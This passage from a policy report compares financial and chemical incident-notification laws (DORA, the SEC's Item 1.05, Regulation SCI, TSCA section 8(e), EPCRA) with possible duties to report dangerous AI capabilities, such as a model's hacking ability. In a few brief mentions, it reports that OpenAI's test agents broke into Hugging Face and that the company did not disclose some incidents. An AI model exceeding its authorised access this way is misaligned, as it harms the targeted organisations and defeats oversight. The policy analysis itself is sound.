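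The main difficulty is reaching everyone who needs the warning. A bank's provider has a contract with every bank it must warn, but Anthropic has no dealings with most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. CISA or the ISACs would have to keep the contact list or pass on the warning. A warning sent that widely would also soon become public, so it could describe the model's ability but not the unpatched flaws. And if five developers reached the same level within a year, a water plant's operators would learn very little from the fifth notice. A workable duty would probably require a new notice only when a model was clearly more capable than those owners had already heard about.

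The existing rule has a gap. A developer that supplies a model for a bank's core services might already have to notify the bank if hackers took the model offline for an afternoon, but it would not have to notify the bank if it discovered that the same model could break into the bank's systems.

### Three reports under DORA

Since January 17, 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms, trading venues and most other financial companies. It requires three reports on a major incident. The first is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it became aware of the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one.

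For example, suppose a bank notices an outage at noon on Monday and classifies it as major at 2 p.m. The first report is due by 6 p.m. that day. If the bank files it then, the intermediate report is due by 6 p.m. on Thursday. If the bank doesn't classify the outage as major until Wednesday, it has four hours from then to file the first report, even though the 24-hour limit has passed.

DORA has produced much better public figures than the American bank rule. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three bodies that coordinate financial supervision in the EU, counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year. About half involved system failures, and 10% were cybersecurity incidents. Failures at suppliers and other third parties caused 29%, which supports the American idea of making providers warn their customers.

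The count leaves out about 15% (roughly 600) of the incidents that firms notified, because no final report had arrived by February 5, 2026. Some of those reports were not yet due, since a firm that updates its intermediate report gets another month. The reports also varied in quality. Almost 40% gave the cost of the incident as zero, although staff time counts as a cost, and a few firms entered dates in the field for money recovered.

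The authorities suggest that the low number of cybersecurity incidents shows that firms' defenses are working. That may be right for 2025, but Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, and the authorities also urge firms in the same report to keep pace with "highly capable AI-driven tools".

Under DORA, if a major incident affects customers' financial interests, the firm must tell them without undue delay and explain what it has done about it. National supervisors send incident reports to the European authorities and the European Central Bank (ECB), which can alert supervisors in other countries. About a third of the 2025 incidents had cross-border effects.

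DORA also lets a firm voluntarily notify its supervisor of a significant cyber threat, meaning one that could cause a major incident but hasn't yet. This is the part of EU financial law that best fits a capability jump. Although notifying the supervisor is optional, the firm must, "where applicable", tell clients who might be affected how to protect themselves.

Both provisions are weak because they depend on a financial firm knowing about the threat, and few firms knew in early April. JPMorgan Chase had access to Mythos Preview from the start and owns a bank in Frankfurt that the ECB supervises. That bank could perhaps have sent a voluntary notice, but it had no obligation to, and the notice would have been confidential.

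### Why DORA could not supply Mythos

In the week of May 25, the ECB called in euro-area banks to discuss the risks from Mythos, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said that attackers could now work out in about thirty minutes what a software patch had fixed, which used to take several weeks. Banks therefore had to install patches much faster, but they still had no access to the model that would help them find the flaws first.

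The ECB can order a bank with weak systems to produce a repair plan with deadlines and dedicated staff. Under DORA, the more important firms must undergo tests in which specialists imitate real attackers, but DORA doesn't require anyone to provide the tools for those tests.

Supervisors also have some power over technology suppliers. DORA lets the European authorities designate suppliers as critical, demand information from them and inspect them. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Designation depends largely on how much financial firms rely on a supplier, and European banks could hardly rely on a model that Anthropic wouldn't let them use. Oversight of a designated supplier covers only the services it already provides, so even designation would not have let the authorities make Anthropic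 offer a new one.

American banks had no legal right to the model either. ActuIA attributes the difference between Washington and Frankfurt to Anthropic's commercial decision about whom to include. A law that makes banks report incidents keeps supervisors well informed about the banks, but it gives them no rights over a company outside the financial system.

### Telling investors within four business days

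Companies listed in the United States have to disclose serious cyber incidents to everyone at the same time. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a company must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The notice goes under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for major corporate news, and describes the incident and its likely effect on the business.

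The time before that decision can be much longer. A list of filings from the data vendor sec-api.io, *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, includes AdaptHealth, which supplies medical equipment to patients at home. On June 15, 2026, an attacker claimed to have breached the company. AdaptHealth judged the incident material on Saturday, June 27, and filed its notice on July 2, which was the deadline and 17 days after the claim. The rule forbids "unreasonable delay" in reaching a decision, but a company investigating a complicated breach can often justify two weeks.

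Companies that filed in the rule's first 100 days were faster, taking an average of 5.45 business days from detecting an incident to disclosing it, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024). That average somewhat understates the usual delay, because a company that needed four months to disclose could not have been included.

Many of those early notices also said that the incident had had no material effect, so the companies didn't need to file them under that heading. In May 2024, an official responsible for corporate disclosure warned in a statement published by the SEC (2024) that this could confuse investors. He asked companies to use another heading, such as Item 8.01 ("other events"), unless they had decided that an incident was material.

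Companies seem to have taken the advice. Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by February 2025. By May 2026 the firm's count had risen only to 29, while 50 had disclosed incidents under Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Few of these voluntary notices were followed by a finding that the incident was material. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to sort almost 293,000 filings. About two-thirds of the cyber incidents it identified in filings made after the rule took effect were reported under items other than 1.05.

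There are two plausible explanations. Companies may be giving the public a useful early warning before they know how bad an incident is. They may also be avoiding a formal finding of materiality and the duties that follow from it. Outsiders can't tell from the filings which is more common, because they don't see how companies reached their decisions.

As of May 2026, the SEC had not penalized any company specifically for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 notice, though it had penalized poor handling of earlier incidents. For example, the printing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million over a 2021 breach, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

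In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal its cybersecurity disclosure rule or narrow it significantly, according to *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026). Early publicity can help criminals. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack. The SEC doesn't appear to have acted on the request, and the rule still seems to be in force.

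For an infrastructure owner, the materiality test is a bigger problem than the deadline. A breach at a large equipment maker might barely affect its profits and still expose every small utility that uses its controllers. Under Item 1.05, an AI developer with listed shares would have to disclose a material breach of its own systems, but discovering that its model could break into other organizations' systems would not count as an incident.

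### Delay with a time limit

A company can postpone an Item 1.05 notice if the attorney general determines that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company requests the delay through the FBI, according to the Justice Department. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to another 30 and then by up to 60 more, the law firm WSGR explains. A delay beyond 120 days also requires an SEC order.

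Companies had used the provision "several times" by June 2024, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. AT&T soon became the best-known example. It learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12. Affected customers had waited almost three months, but the filing gave the date of each approval.

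The withheld cryptography findings of 2026 had no such public timetable. A limit like the SEC's would have required a named official to decide, by a known date, whether hospitals and banks could at least learn which algorithm was weak. It would not have forced anyone to publish an attack method after 120 days, because officials could still have sought an extension.

### Exchanges and clearing houses

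Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, has the shortest deadline in this field. It covers a few dozen organizations at the center of the securities markets, including stock exchanges and clearing houses, which complete trades between buyers and sellers. An exchange must notify the SEC immediately once responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that a serious disruption, a compliance failure or an intrusion has occurred. The first notice can be a phone call, but a written notice must follow within 24 hours. If the exchange reasonably judges the effects trivial, it only has to keep a record of the event and, for disruptions and intrusions, include it in a quarterly report.

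Two of the SEC's five commissioners thought the $10 million penalty against the New York Stock Exchange's owner was an overreaction to a minor incident. The incident does seem to have been minor, but if firms could wait to see whether an intrusion was serious before reporting it, the SEC would learn about the dangerous ones days late.

The regulation also requires an exchange to promptly notify any members an incident may have affected, or all its members if the incident is major. The exchange can delay notice of an intrusion while disclosure would probably endanger its systems or an investigation, but it must record its reasons.

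The SEC later proposed extending the rule to more firms and requiring immediate notice of more events, including attacks that block access to a system, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Looks to Overhaul Regs SCI, SP*. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and the original rule appears to remain in force.

Like exchanges, frontier AI developers are few, and many other organizations depend on them. An immediate phone call would take these companies little effort. Deciding what should prompt the call is harder, because a new ability may emerge over weeks of testing, whereas an exchange can usually tell that trading has stopped.

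### Supervisors who are already there

Bank regulators get information from examinations as well as notices. OCC examiners work with the largest banks year-round, and smaller banks generally have a full examination every 12 to 18 months. Examiners can read internal records and question staff. A bank can also show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in court.

This makes informal contact more useful. A bank that isn't sure whether an outage is serious enough to report can call its regulator and ask, which the three agencies encouraged banks to do when they issued the 36-hour rule. The bank also has a reason to be candid, since examiners may find the incident in its records a few months later. Officials can use these relationships to warn banks too, as the Treasury and the Federal Reserve did in April when they summoned the bank chiefs over Mythos.

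Supervisors in constant contact with a bank can become too accommodating, or notice a problem and fail to press the bank to fix it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Supervisors can also use their influence unfairly, so banks have a right to appeal. In February 2026 the OCC proposed changes meant to make those appeals more independent (*Bank Appeals Process*, 2026).

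AI has no full equivalent. CAISI comes closest in the United States, because its staff test successive models from the same companies and get to know the people who build them, but it can do this only by agreement with the companies. The EU's AI Office has legal powers but few staff to use them. New York's new AI office may benefit from the experience of the financial regulator that houses it.

In the Hugging Face case, an examiner with regular access to OpenAI's test records would have had a good chance of finding the incidents that, according to California's complaint, the company never made public. The examiner might also have asked, before the July attack, about the irregular activity in May.

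The US government now has some of the informal influence over AI companies that bank supervisors have over banks. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, the company complied. A bank facing a comparable demand would know which law its supervisor was acting under and where to appeal, but OpenAI had no published procedure for establishing the legal basis of the request or appealing it.

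### The five questions

| Question | US bank rule | DORA | SEC Item 1.05 | Regulation SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the notice? | An incident that materially disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to | A major incident | An incident the company judges material | A disruption, compliance failure or intrusion |
| How long does the clock run? | 36 hours from the bank's determination | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; then 72 hours and a month | Four business days from the judgment | Immediately, then 24 hours for a written notice |
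| Who receives it? | The bank's main federal regulator | The national or European supervisor | The public | The SEC |
| Who must warn those exposed? | Service providers must warn their banks | The firm must warn affected clients | The public notice is the warning | The exchange must warn its members |
| What record or penalty follows? | A confidential notice; ordinary bank enforcement | Three confidential reports and public annual totals; penalties set by each country | A public filing; no penalty for lateness by May 2026 | Written filings; $10 million in the 2024 case |

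Direct warnings are more common in finance than in the AI laws, but they mostly go to parties that already do business with the firm. The intruders at the New York Stock Exchange's owner used an unknown flaw in remote-access equipment that a power company might also have been running. Even if the exchange had called the SEC within the hour, Regulation SCI would not have required anyone to tell the power company.

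## Chemicals: notices before manufacture, risk reports and release alarms

American chemical companies have to notify officials before they make a new substance, when they learn that a substance is dangerous, and when some of it escapes. The second duty is the closest existing precedent for reporting a dangerous AI capability, because a company must report once it has evidence of the danger, even if nobody has been harmed. Banks and stock exchanges, by contrast, mostly report things that have already gone wrong.

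### Ninety days before manufacture

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), in force since 1977, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it manufactures a new chemical or puts an existing one to a significant new use. The U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* requires at least 90 days' notice.

A chemical counts as new if it is not on EPA's inventory of substances in US commerce. The company must include all the data it has in the notice, but does not have to run a standard set of safety tests first. EPA warns that it may fill gaps in a notice with default values, which gives companies some reason to test.

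Even after 90 days, a company cannot start making a new chemical until EPA has made one of five determinations. These range from a finding that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk to a finding that it does, according to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. EPA describes the program as a "gatekeeper" that can impose conditions or ban production. By comparison, under the June 2026 order on AI models, the government can get at most 30 days' early access, and a developer can decline to take part.

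Two recent changes affect how fast EPA works. It now offers priority review for new chemicals connected with certain data center projects, so the growth of AI is speeding up some chemical reviews. On September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extends EPA's authority to charge companies fees under TSCA (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

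### Section 8(e): reporting what a company has learned

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The statutory text is in EPA's *Basic Information*.

In practice, "immediately" means within 30 calendar days of obtaining the information. Until 2003 the period was 15 working days. EPA sets different deadlines for contamination. Companies must report emergencies by telephone at once and have 90 days to report other cases. If a solvent's maker learned on March 1 that the solvent had caused birth defects in a rat study, it would have until March 31 to report the result, even if every worker and customer was healthy.

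A duty to report known risks might tempt companies to avoid learning about them. EPA therefore counts as "known" anything that a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know, and it does not accept negligence or deliberate avoidance as an excuse. But section 8(e) doesn't require companies to look for risks. An AI developer under the same rule might be able to skip a test, though it could not ignore an alarming result from a test it had run.

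EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) usefully narrows the duty. For example, a company that finds a chemical in a river must report it only if the chemical is known to cause serious harm, its spread is wide and previously unsuspected, and significant exposure has happened or is substantially likely. The guidance also tells companies to disregard a chemical's economic and social benefits when judging whether a risk is substantial. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not justify keeping quiet about a model's hacking ability by saying that the model also helps defenders.

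A company does not have to report information if it actually knows that EPA already has it. A similar exemption for AI developers would reduce duplicate notices about the same capability, but it would also make disputes more likely over how much officials already knew.

According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, if a company has no established procedure for reporting substantial risks, all its officers and employees remain individually liable for reporting them. A similar rule might have encouraged staff at the New York Stock Exchange's owner to call the compliance department sooner.

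An AI version of section 8(e) would have applied to Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic's tests showed how often the model could turn Firefox flaws into working attacks. But if Anthropic had obtained that result on March 15, for example, the 30-day deadline would have fallen on April 14, a week after it made the result public. A law on AI capabilities could sensibly copy the trigger in section 8(e) but would need a much shorter deadline.

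### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The best-known section 8(e) case concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont had used it since 1951, long before TSCA, so no one had to file a premanufacture notice. PFOA stays in the human body for years. Most of the following dates come from *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement.

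- On June 15, 1981, DuPont had blood test results showing that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. This was the first direct evidence of such a transfer in humans.
- By the mid-1980s, the company had detected PFOA in public water supplies in West Virginia and Ohio, according to EPA (2004). In 1987 it understood that water in nearby homes exceeded its own guideline of 1 part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.
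- On June 6, 1997, DuPont answered a request from EPA for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. It left out the 1981 results.
- On March 6, 2001, Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local residents, sent EPA documents that he had obtained by suing DuPont. EPA learned of the 1981 results from him.
- In July 2004, EPA filed its first complaint.
- On September 15, 2004, Bilott sent EPA blood results from 12 residents. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, against a national average of about 5.
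- On December 14, 2005, EPA announced a settlement. DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects, according to EPA (2005). Seven of the eight counts were under section 8(e).

EPA had waited almost 20 years for a report that was due within weeks. DuPont said that it had already submitted similar data from laboratory animals, and that the human results only confirmed them. The company settled "without any admission of liability", as ENR reported. Its defense has some basis, since a company has to make the first judgment about whether a finding adds anything. But EPA had no other human data on the question, and it had asked DuPont directly in 1997.

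Nobody can know what EPA would have done with the results in 1981. Its complaint, quoted by the campaign group EWG, claimed only that the agency's review of PFOA "might have been more expeditious". Later events suggest that information mattered a good deal. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* describes orders to supply clean water to people near the plant. The 2002 order applied where PFOA levels in water exceeded 150 parts per billion. The 2006 order lowered that threshold to 0.5, and by 2017 it was 0.07, about 2,000 times stricter than the first. EPA based these orders partly on information it had gathered through the enforcement case.

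### From $184 million to $10 million

EPA could in theory have asked for far more. The law allowed $25,000 for each day of violation until January 1997 and $27,500 after that. For the 1981 results alone, Nakayama calculated 5,709 days at the lower rate and 1,495 at the higher one:

5,709 × $25,000 + 1,495 × $27,500 = $183,837,500

EPA settled for about 6% of that sum because it feared losing in court on two points. Its policy reserved full daily penalties for silence that had "directly disrupted" its work on a risk. If a judge found that DuPont's silence had not done so, the penalty would be one-thirtieth as large, or about $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit ruled out penalties for anything before July 1999. Winning that argument alone would have cut the penalty to about $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both arguments, the penalty for this count would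 have been roughly $553,000.

The count on drinking water was even weaker. In 1991 EPA had offered to let companies audit their own files and settle old violations cheaply, but its instructions were so confusing that a judge couldn't work out which reports EPA had excused. More than 120 companies settled under that program, so DuPont was far from the only company that had failed to report.

The penalty was still the largest EPA had ever obtained through its administrative process. Nakayama wrote that companies had sent in significantly more reports since the first complaint. EPA had an interest in presenting the settlement as a deterrent, but one would expect an increase after such a public case. DuPont's settlement with local residents cost it much more, at least $108 million, according to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*.

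The case shows how hard it is to enforce a duty to report knowledge. Unlike an explosion, a test result may stay hidden in a company's files for decades. EPA found out because private litigants could demand documents, much as California's investigators learned of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. A law modeled on section 8(e) would need some way for officials to find out what developers know, such as inspections or protection for whistleblowers. It should also start the five-year limit when officials discover the violation, to avoid the difficulty EPA had.

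### When a chemical escapes

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) in 1986, after the disaster in Bhopal, India, raised fears about American chemical plants. If more than a set quantity of a listed chemical escapes, the plant's owner must notify state and local officials immediately. The owner can do so "by such means as telephone, radio, or in person" (EPA, 2022).

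The local notice goes to the emergency coordinator of a local emergency planning committee. There are roughly 3,500 planning districts, and each committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, community groups, journalists and people from the plants. The committee writes a plan in advance that covers evacuation routes and how to warn the public. The recipient is therefore supposed to know whom to warn before a notice arrives, which makes the onward warning more reliable than under most other laws.

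EPA's *Guide to EPCRA* (2025) describes a parallel duty to call the National Response Center, a federal hotline. According to EPA's *EPCRA Emergency Release Notifications*, the owner must also send a written report as soon as practicable, and the state and local bodies must make it public.

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, separately requires owners to report within eight hours any accidental release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting an accidental release* (2024), an owner that has already called the hotline can instead send the Board the reference number from that call within 30 minutes of making it. The Board had proposed a four-hour limit but doubled it after companies objected, according to AIHA's *CSB Approves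 Final Rule on Accidental Chemical Release Reporting*.

The CSB publishes volumes of reports on these incidents so that other plants can learn from them. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the Board. Closure would remove the independent investigators who work out what happened and publish their findings, though the duty to call the hotline or local officials would remain.

### What the firefighters in West knew

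On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. The company stored ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode when hot or contaminated.

CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) traces who knew about the plant's ammonium nitrate before the explosion. Since 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) had required plants to report chemicals that terrorists might steal or blow up. The West plant held up to 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, about 60 times the 2,000-pound reporting threshold, but never filed a report. The department did not know about the stockpile until the explosion. It later accepted a late filing and did not cite the company.

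This omission does not fully explain the deaths, because the company had told the local fire department how much ammonium nitrate was on site and where. Some of the firefighters who responded knew it was there but did not expect it to explode. They were more worried about a leak of ammonia gas, which they had practiced for. The state's manual for certifying firefighters to handle hazardous materials did not cover the explosion risk.

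Local planning had also failed. The company reported its ammonia every year from 2000 but first listed ammonium nitrate on its inventory form for 2012. County officials mistakenly thought an exemption for fertilizer retailers covered the plant, and they left it out of their emergency plan. The exemption did not apply to planning for the ammonia or to fertilizers that the company blended itself. The company did not appear on the attendance list of any planning committee meeting in more than 21 years.

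At two other Texas fires, better-informed crews pulled back. In Bryan in 2009, firefighters heard that a welder had heated a bin of ammonium nitrate. They let the building burn while officials evacuated more than 80,000 people, and nobody died. The CSB found no sign that a report on the lessons from that fire had reached West, about 100 miles away. Before the 2014 fire in Athens, the fire chief had studied the West explosion and visited the local fertilizer store several times. He kept his crew back, and no one was hurt.

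The firefighters in West had the name of the chemical but no explanation of its danger. Anthropic's Australian briefings had the opposite fault, since infrastructure owners heard about a danger but not about the model that made it urgent. A notice about an AI capability would need to identify the model, explain the danger and include advice on what to do. A water utility that learned only that a model had scored well on a browser test might reasonably take no action.

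### The lapse of the security program

A CFATS inspection might have caught the storage conditions in West, although the program's main purpose was to prevent terrorism. There have been no such inspections since the program's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House voted 409–1 that month to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023).

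Since then, plants have not had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, as CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* explains. The lapse affected more than 3,000 high-risk sites, according to Chemistry World. CISA continued to offer them help through a voluntary program called ChemLock.

The program apparently remained lapsed in September 2026. That month, *Chemical Security*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, recommended that officials provide options for voluntary checks of workers for terrorist ties. GAO counted 89 million people who lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025. A notification duty can therefore turn back into a voluntary arrangement even when almost every member of the House supports it. Any AI capabilities law with an expiry date would run the same risk.

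### The public's right to know

EPCRA gives people access to much of what plants report. Anyone can ask for a plant's chemical inventory, and officials must publish a notice at least once a year explaining how. A resident of West could have asked, though the plant's inventory forms from before 2012 would have shown only the ammonia.

Trade secrecy is one of two interests that limit disclosure. The City of Montgomery's *EPCRA Requirements* explains that a plant that justifies its trade secret claim to EPA can withhold a chemical's exact identity from several kinds of report, but not from emergency release notices. Companies can also keep chemical names secret in TSCA filings. In the DuPont case, EPA penalized the company for withholding three studies in which rats inhaled chemicals related to PFOA, but the public could not learn which chemicals they were.

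The other is security, since a list of dangerous plants could help someone choose a target. In April 2025, after industry groups raised this concern, EPA took down a website that let people look up high-risk plants near their homes. People can still read the plants' risk plans by appointment in federal reading rooms. The restriction makes it harder to collect information on hundreds of sites, but also harder for residents to check a single plant nearby.

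EPCRA handles the conflict partly by giving different audiences different details. A plant can keep the exact location of a chemical from the public, but it must give it to the fire department on request. Officials could have treated the withheld cryptography findings similarly. The chemical rules also make a company justify secrecy to a regulator, whereas AI companies and officials have decided between themselves what to keep secret.

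### Where the comparison with AI fails

Geography is the most obvious difference. A toxic cloud threatens the people downwind, so a local committee can plan for it. An AI model can help attack a hospital thousands of miles from the company that trained it, so the developer has no particular neighborhood to warn.

Chemical regulators can also remove a danger more completely. A notice about a chemical can lead EPA to ban it, which stops every company from making it in the United States. Restricting one AI model does little about the next developer, who may reach the same ability within a year, so a notice about an AI capability mostly gives defenders time to prepare.

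Warnings can also help people who want to do harm. Telling the public that a model can break a certain kind of software might point attackers toward it, whereas telling the residents of Parkersburg about their water would not have made PFOA more poisonous.

A premanufacture notice fits AI least well. A chemist can make a few grams of a substance and test it before anyone builds a factory, and TSCA exempts small quantities for research. A developer cannot test a finished model's abilities until it has trained the model, and by then the model in the laboratory is as capable as the one it will sell. A 90-day notice before training would therefore give officials little more information than a compute threshold does. A notice before release would leave out the testing period, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

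AI testing also lacks toxicology's standard tests and long record of what they predict. This matters less under a rule like Section 8(e), which requires companies to report information that "reasonably supports" a conclusion about risk, even without proof or an estimate of casualties. But EPA has had decades to tell companies what that phrase means, while an AI regulator would have to start with rougher guidance and expect disputes.

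### The five questions

| Question | Premanufacture notice | Section 8(e) | EPCRA release notice | CSB rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the notice? | A plan to make a new chemical, or a significant new use | Information that reasonably supports a finding of substantial risk | The escape of more than a set quantity of a listed chemical | A release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage |
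| How long does the clock run? | At least 90 days before manufacture | 30 days from obtaining the information; immediately for emergency contamination | Immediately, then a written report as soon as practicable | Eight hours from the release, or 30 minutes from a report to the hotline |
| Who receives it? | EPA | EPA | State and local emergency bodies | The CSB |
| Who must warn those exposed? | Nobody | Nobody | Local officials, under their emergency plan | Nobody |
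| What record or penalty follows? | A filing that may hide trade secrets; daily fines | A filing that may hide trade secrets; daily fines, and $10.25 million for DuPont | A public written report; orders and fines | Published incident reports; EPA can enforce the rule |

Section 8(e) has the right trigger for a capability jump, but it requires a report only to EPA, not to the people at risk. The families around Washington Works would have depended on the agency to act. EPCRA provides for a local warning, but only after the chemical has escaped. A law on AI capabilities could combine the two, so that a new test result would start the reporting deadline and the recipient would already have a plan for telling hospitals and water systems what to do.

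## Which infrastructure owners are told, and which are not

In 2026, whether an infrastructure owner heard early about a jump in AI capabilities depended largely on whom it already knew, because nobody had drawn up a list of whom to warn. Towns with chemical plants have local committees that work this out in advance.

The table compares what eight groups got from private briefings in 2026 with what notification duties would give them. "Nothing known" means there is no public record of a briefing, though a company or an official could have called someone without anyone reporting it.

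| Group | Private briefings in 2026 | Notification duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | The Treasury's warning on April 7; model access for some | Warnings from service providers about disrupted services |
| Small banks | Nothing known | The same warnings from service providers |
| Power companies | Nothing known in April; perhaps model access from June | CISA's anonymized warnings, once CIRCIA's rule takes effect |
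| Water utilities | A White House meeting for American Water; nothing known for small systems | The same CISA warnings |
| Hospitals | Nothing known | The same CISA warnings |
| Control-system vendors | Talks about access by May; outcome unknown | Mostly duties to warn others, in the EU |
| Local governments | Nothing known | New York's AI office may pass reports to them but doesn't have to |
| Operators outside the United States | A warning in Australia that left out Mythos; access for some from June | In the EU, warnings from suppliers about serious threats and exploited flaws |

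No law in the right-hand column would clearly have required anyone to tell these groups what a new model could do. European operators have the strongest legal claim to a warning, while large American banks have benefited most from informal warnings.

### Why briefings go to large firms

Existing contacts explain much of the left-hand column. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve deal with the biggest banks all year, and Anthropic already worked with the big software companies. American Water got its White House meeting, but it is far larger than most utilities. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, told Nextgov/FCW that boards and chief executives, rather than heads of security, were asking about Mythos. People at that level can often reach a senior official, but the manager of a small town's water plant usually can't.

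Access to a model also depends on security. In June, Anthropic made its new partners meet security requirements that many small utilities would probably fail. Morgan Lewis' *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks Flooding the Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* (2026) cites an EPA finding that nearly 70% of the water utilities federal officials inspected in 2024 had failed to meet basic standards, such as changing default passwords. Giving such a utility access to a model that criminals would want to steal could make everyone less safe. This is a reason to withhold the model, but developers can still tell utilities that it exists without requiring a security review.

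The third reason is that some organizations, such as large banks, have engineers who can check a finding and repair the software, so briefing them gets quick results. Officials with little time will tend to start with them. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has said that the government cannot protect every system equally and has to set priorities, according to MeriTalk.

The government would normally correct some of this imbalance. According to Axios, it usually coordinates between big technology vendors and utilities, with CISA taking the lead. In April, however, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, and several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the case.

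### Reports that stop at a regulator

Notification duties would not automatically ensure that infrastructure owners are told, because most such duties require a report to a regulator or an emergency office. The official who receives the report largely decides what happens next.

Laws that require a direct warning mostly make companies warn those they do business with. This works when the danger comes from the product or service. But a hospital at risk from an AI model may never have bought anything from the company that trained it, so a rule that made developers warn their customers would not cover the hospital.

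CIRCIA's draft rule would exempt most small water systems from reporting cyber incidents, which would save them paperwork that would strain them. But if criminals tried a new technique on ten small systems, all ten might be exempt from reporting it, and CISA would have less information to pass on to other systems.

Water also lacks a regulator with clear powers over cybersecurity. Morgan Lewis contrasts water with electric power and pipelines, where federal regulators can set mandatory security rules and seek penalties. In 2023 EPA tried to get states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine sanitary reviews. Several state attorneys general sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, and EPA withdrew the policy. It now promotes voluntary guides and tools. Congress would probably have to give EPA new powers before the agency could enforce a chain of warnings to water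 systems.

### CISA with a third fewer staff

In the United States, many of the warnings passed on to infrastructure owners, whether voluntary or required, would have to go through CISA. By mid-2025 nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, had left or gone off active duty, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) that cites press reports. MeriTalk reported that the agency had 2,389 staff in January 2026 and 3,732 authorized positions. The number of staff fell further during a shutdown of its parent department.

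CISA's budget is also shrinking. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA*, writes that the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million and Congress cut around $300 million. The White House's 2027 request of about $2.49 billion is $386 million less than in 2025 and would eliminate 867 positions.

In that request, the administration proposes abolishing 120 of the 145 positions in CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, which runs the agency's voluntary partnerships and information sharing with industry. This cut matters more for warnings than the request's total. CISA says the money should go to its coordinating role and to the agencies responsible for each sector. That could work if those agencies have good contacts of their own. The agency for water is EPA, which has weak powers over cybersecurity.

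CISA is also trying to rebuild. In September about 250 people had tentative job offers and were waiting for start dates, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Five of the agency's ten regional directors were in acting roles in June, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. Warner, a Democrat and a critic of the cuts, argues that new staff can't easily replace the trust that career officials had built with states and infrastructure owners. He has a point about warnings, because a plant manager is more likely to act on a call from someone familiar.

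On August 25, CISA managers told regional staff to stop performing six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure owners, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In each, a regional adviser met with an operator and asked questions. CISA said the services were redundant. Security Magazine doubted that the loss was as large as it sounded, since regional staff were never going to reach 50,000 small water utilities and no public data shows how many operators used the assessments.

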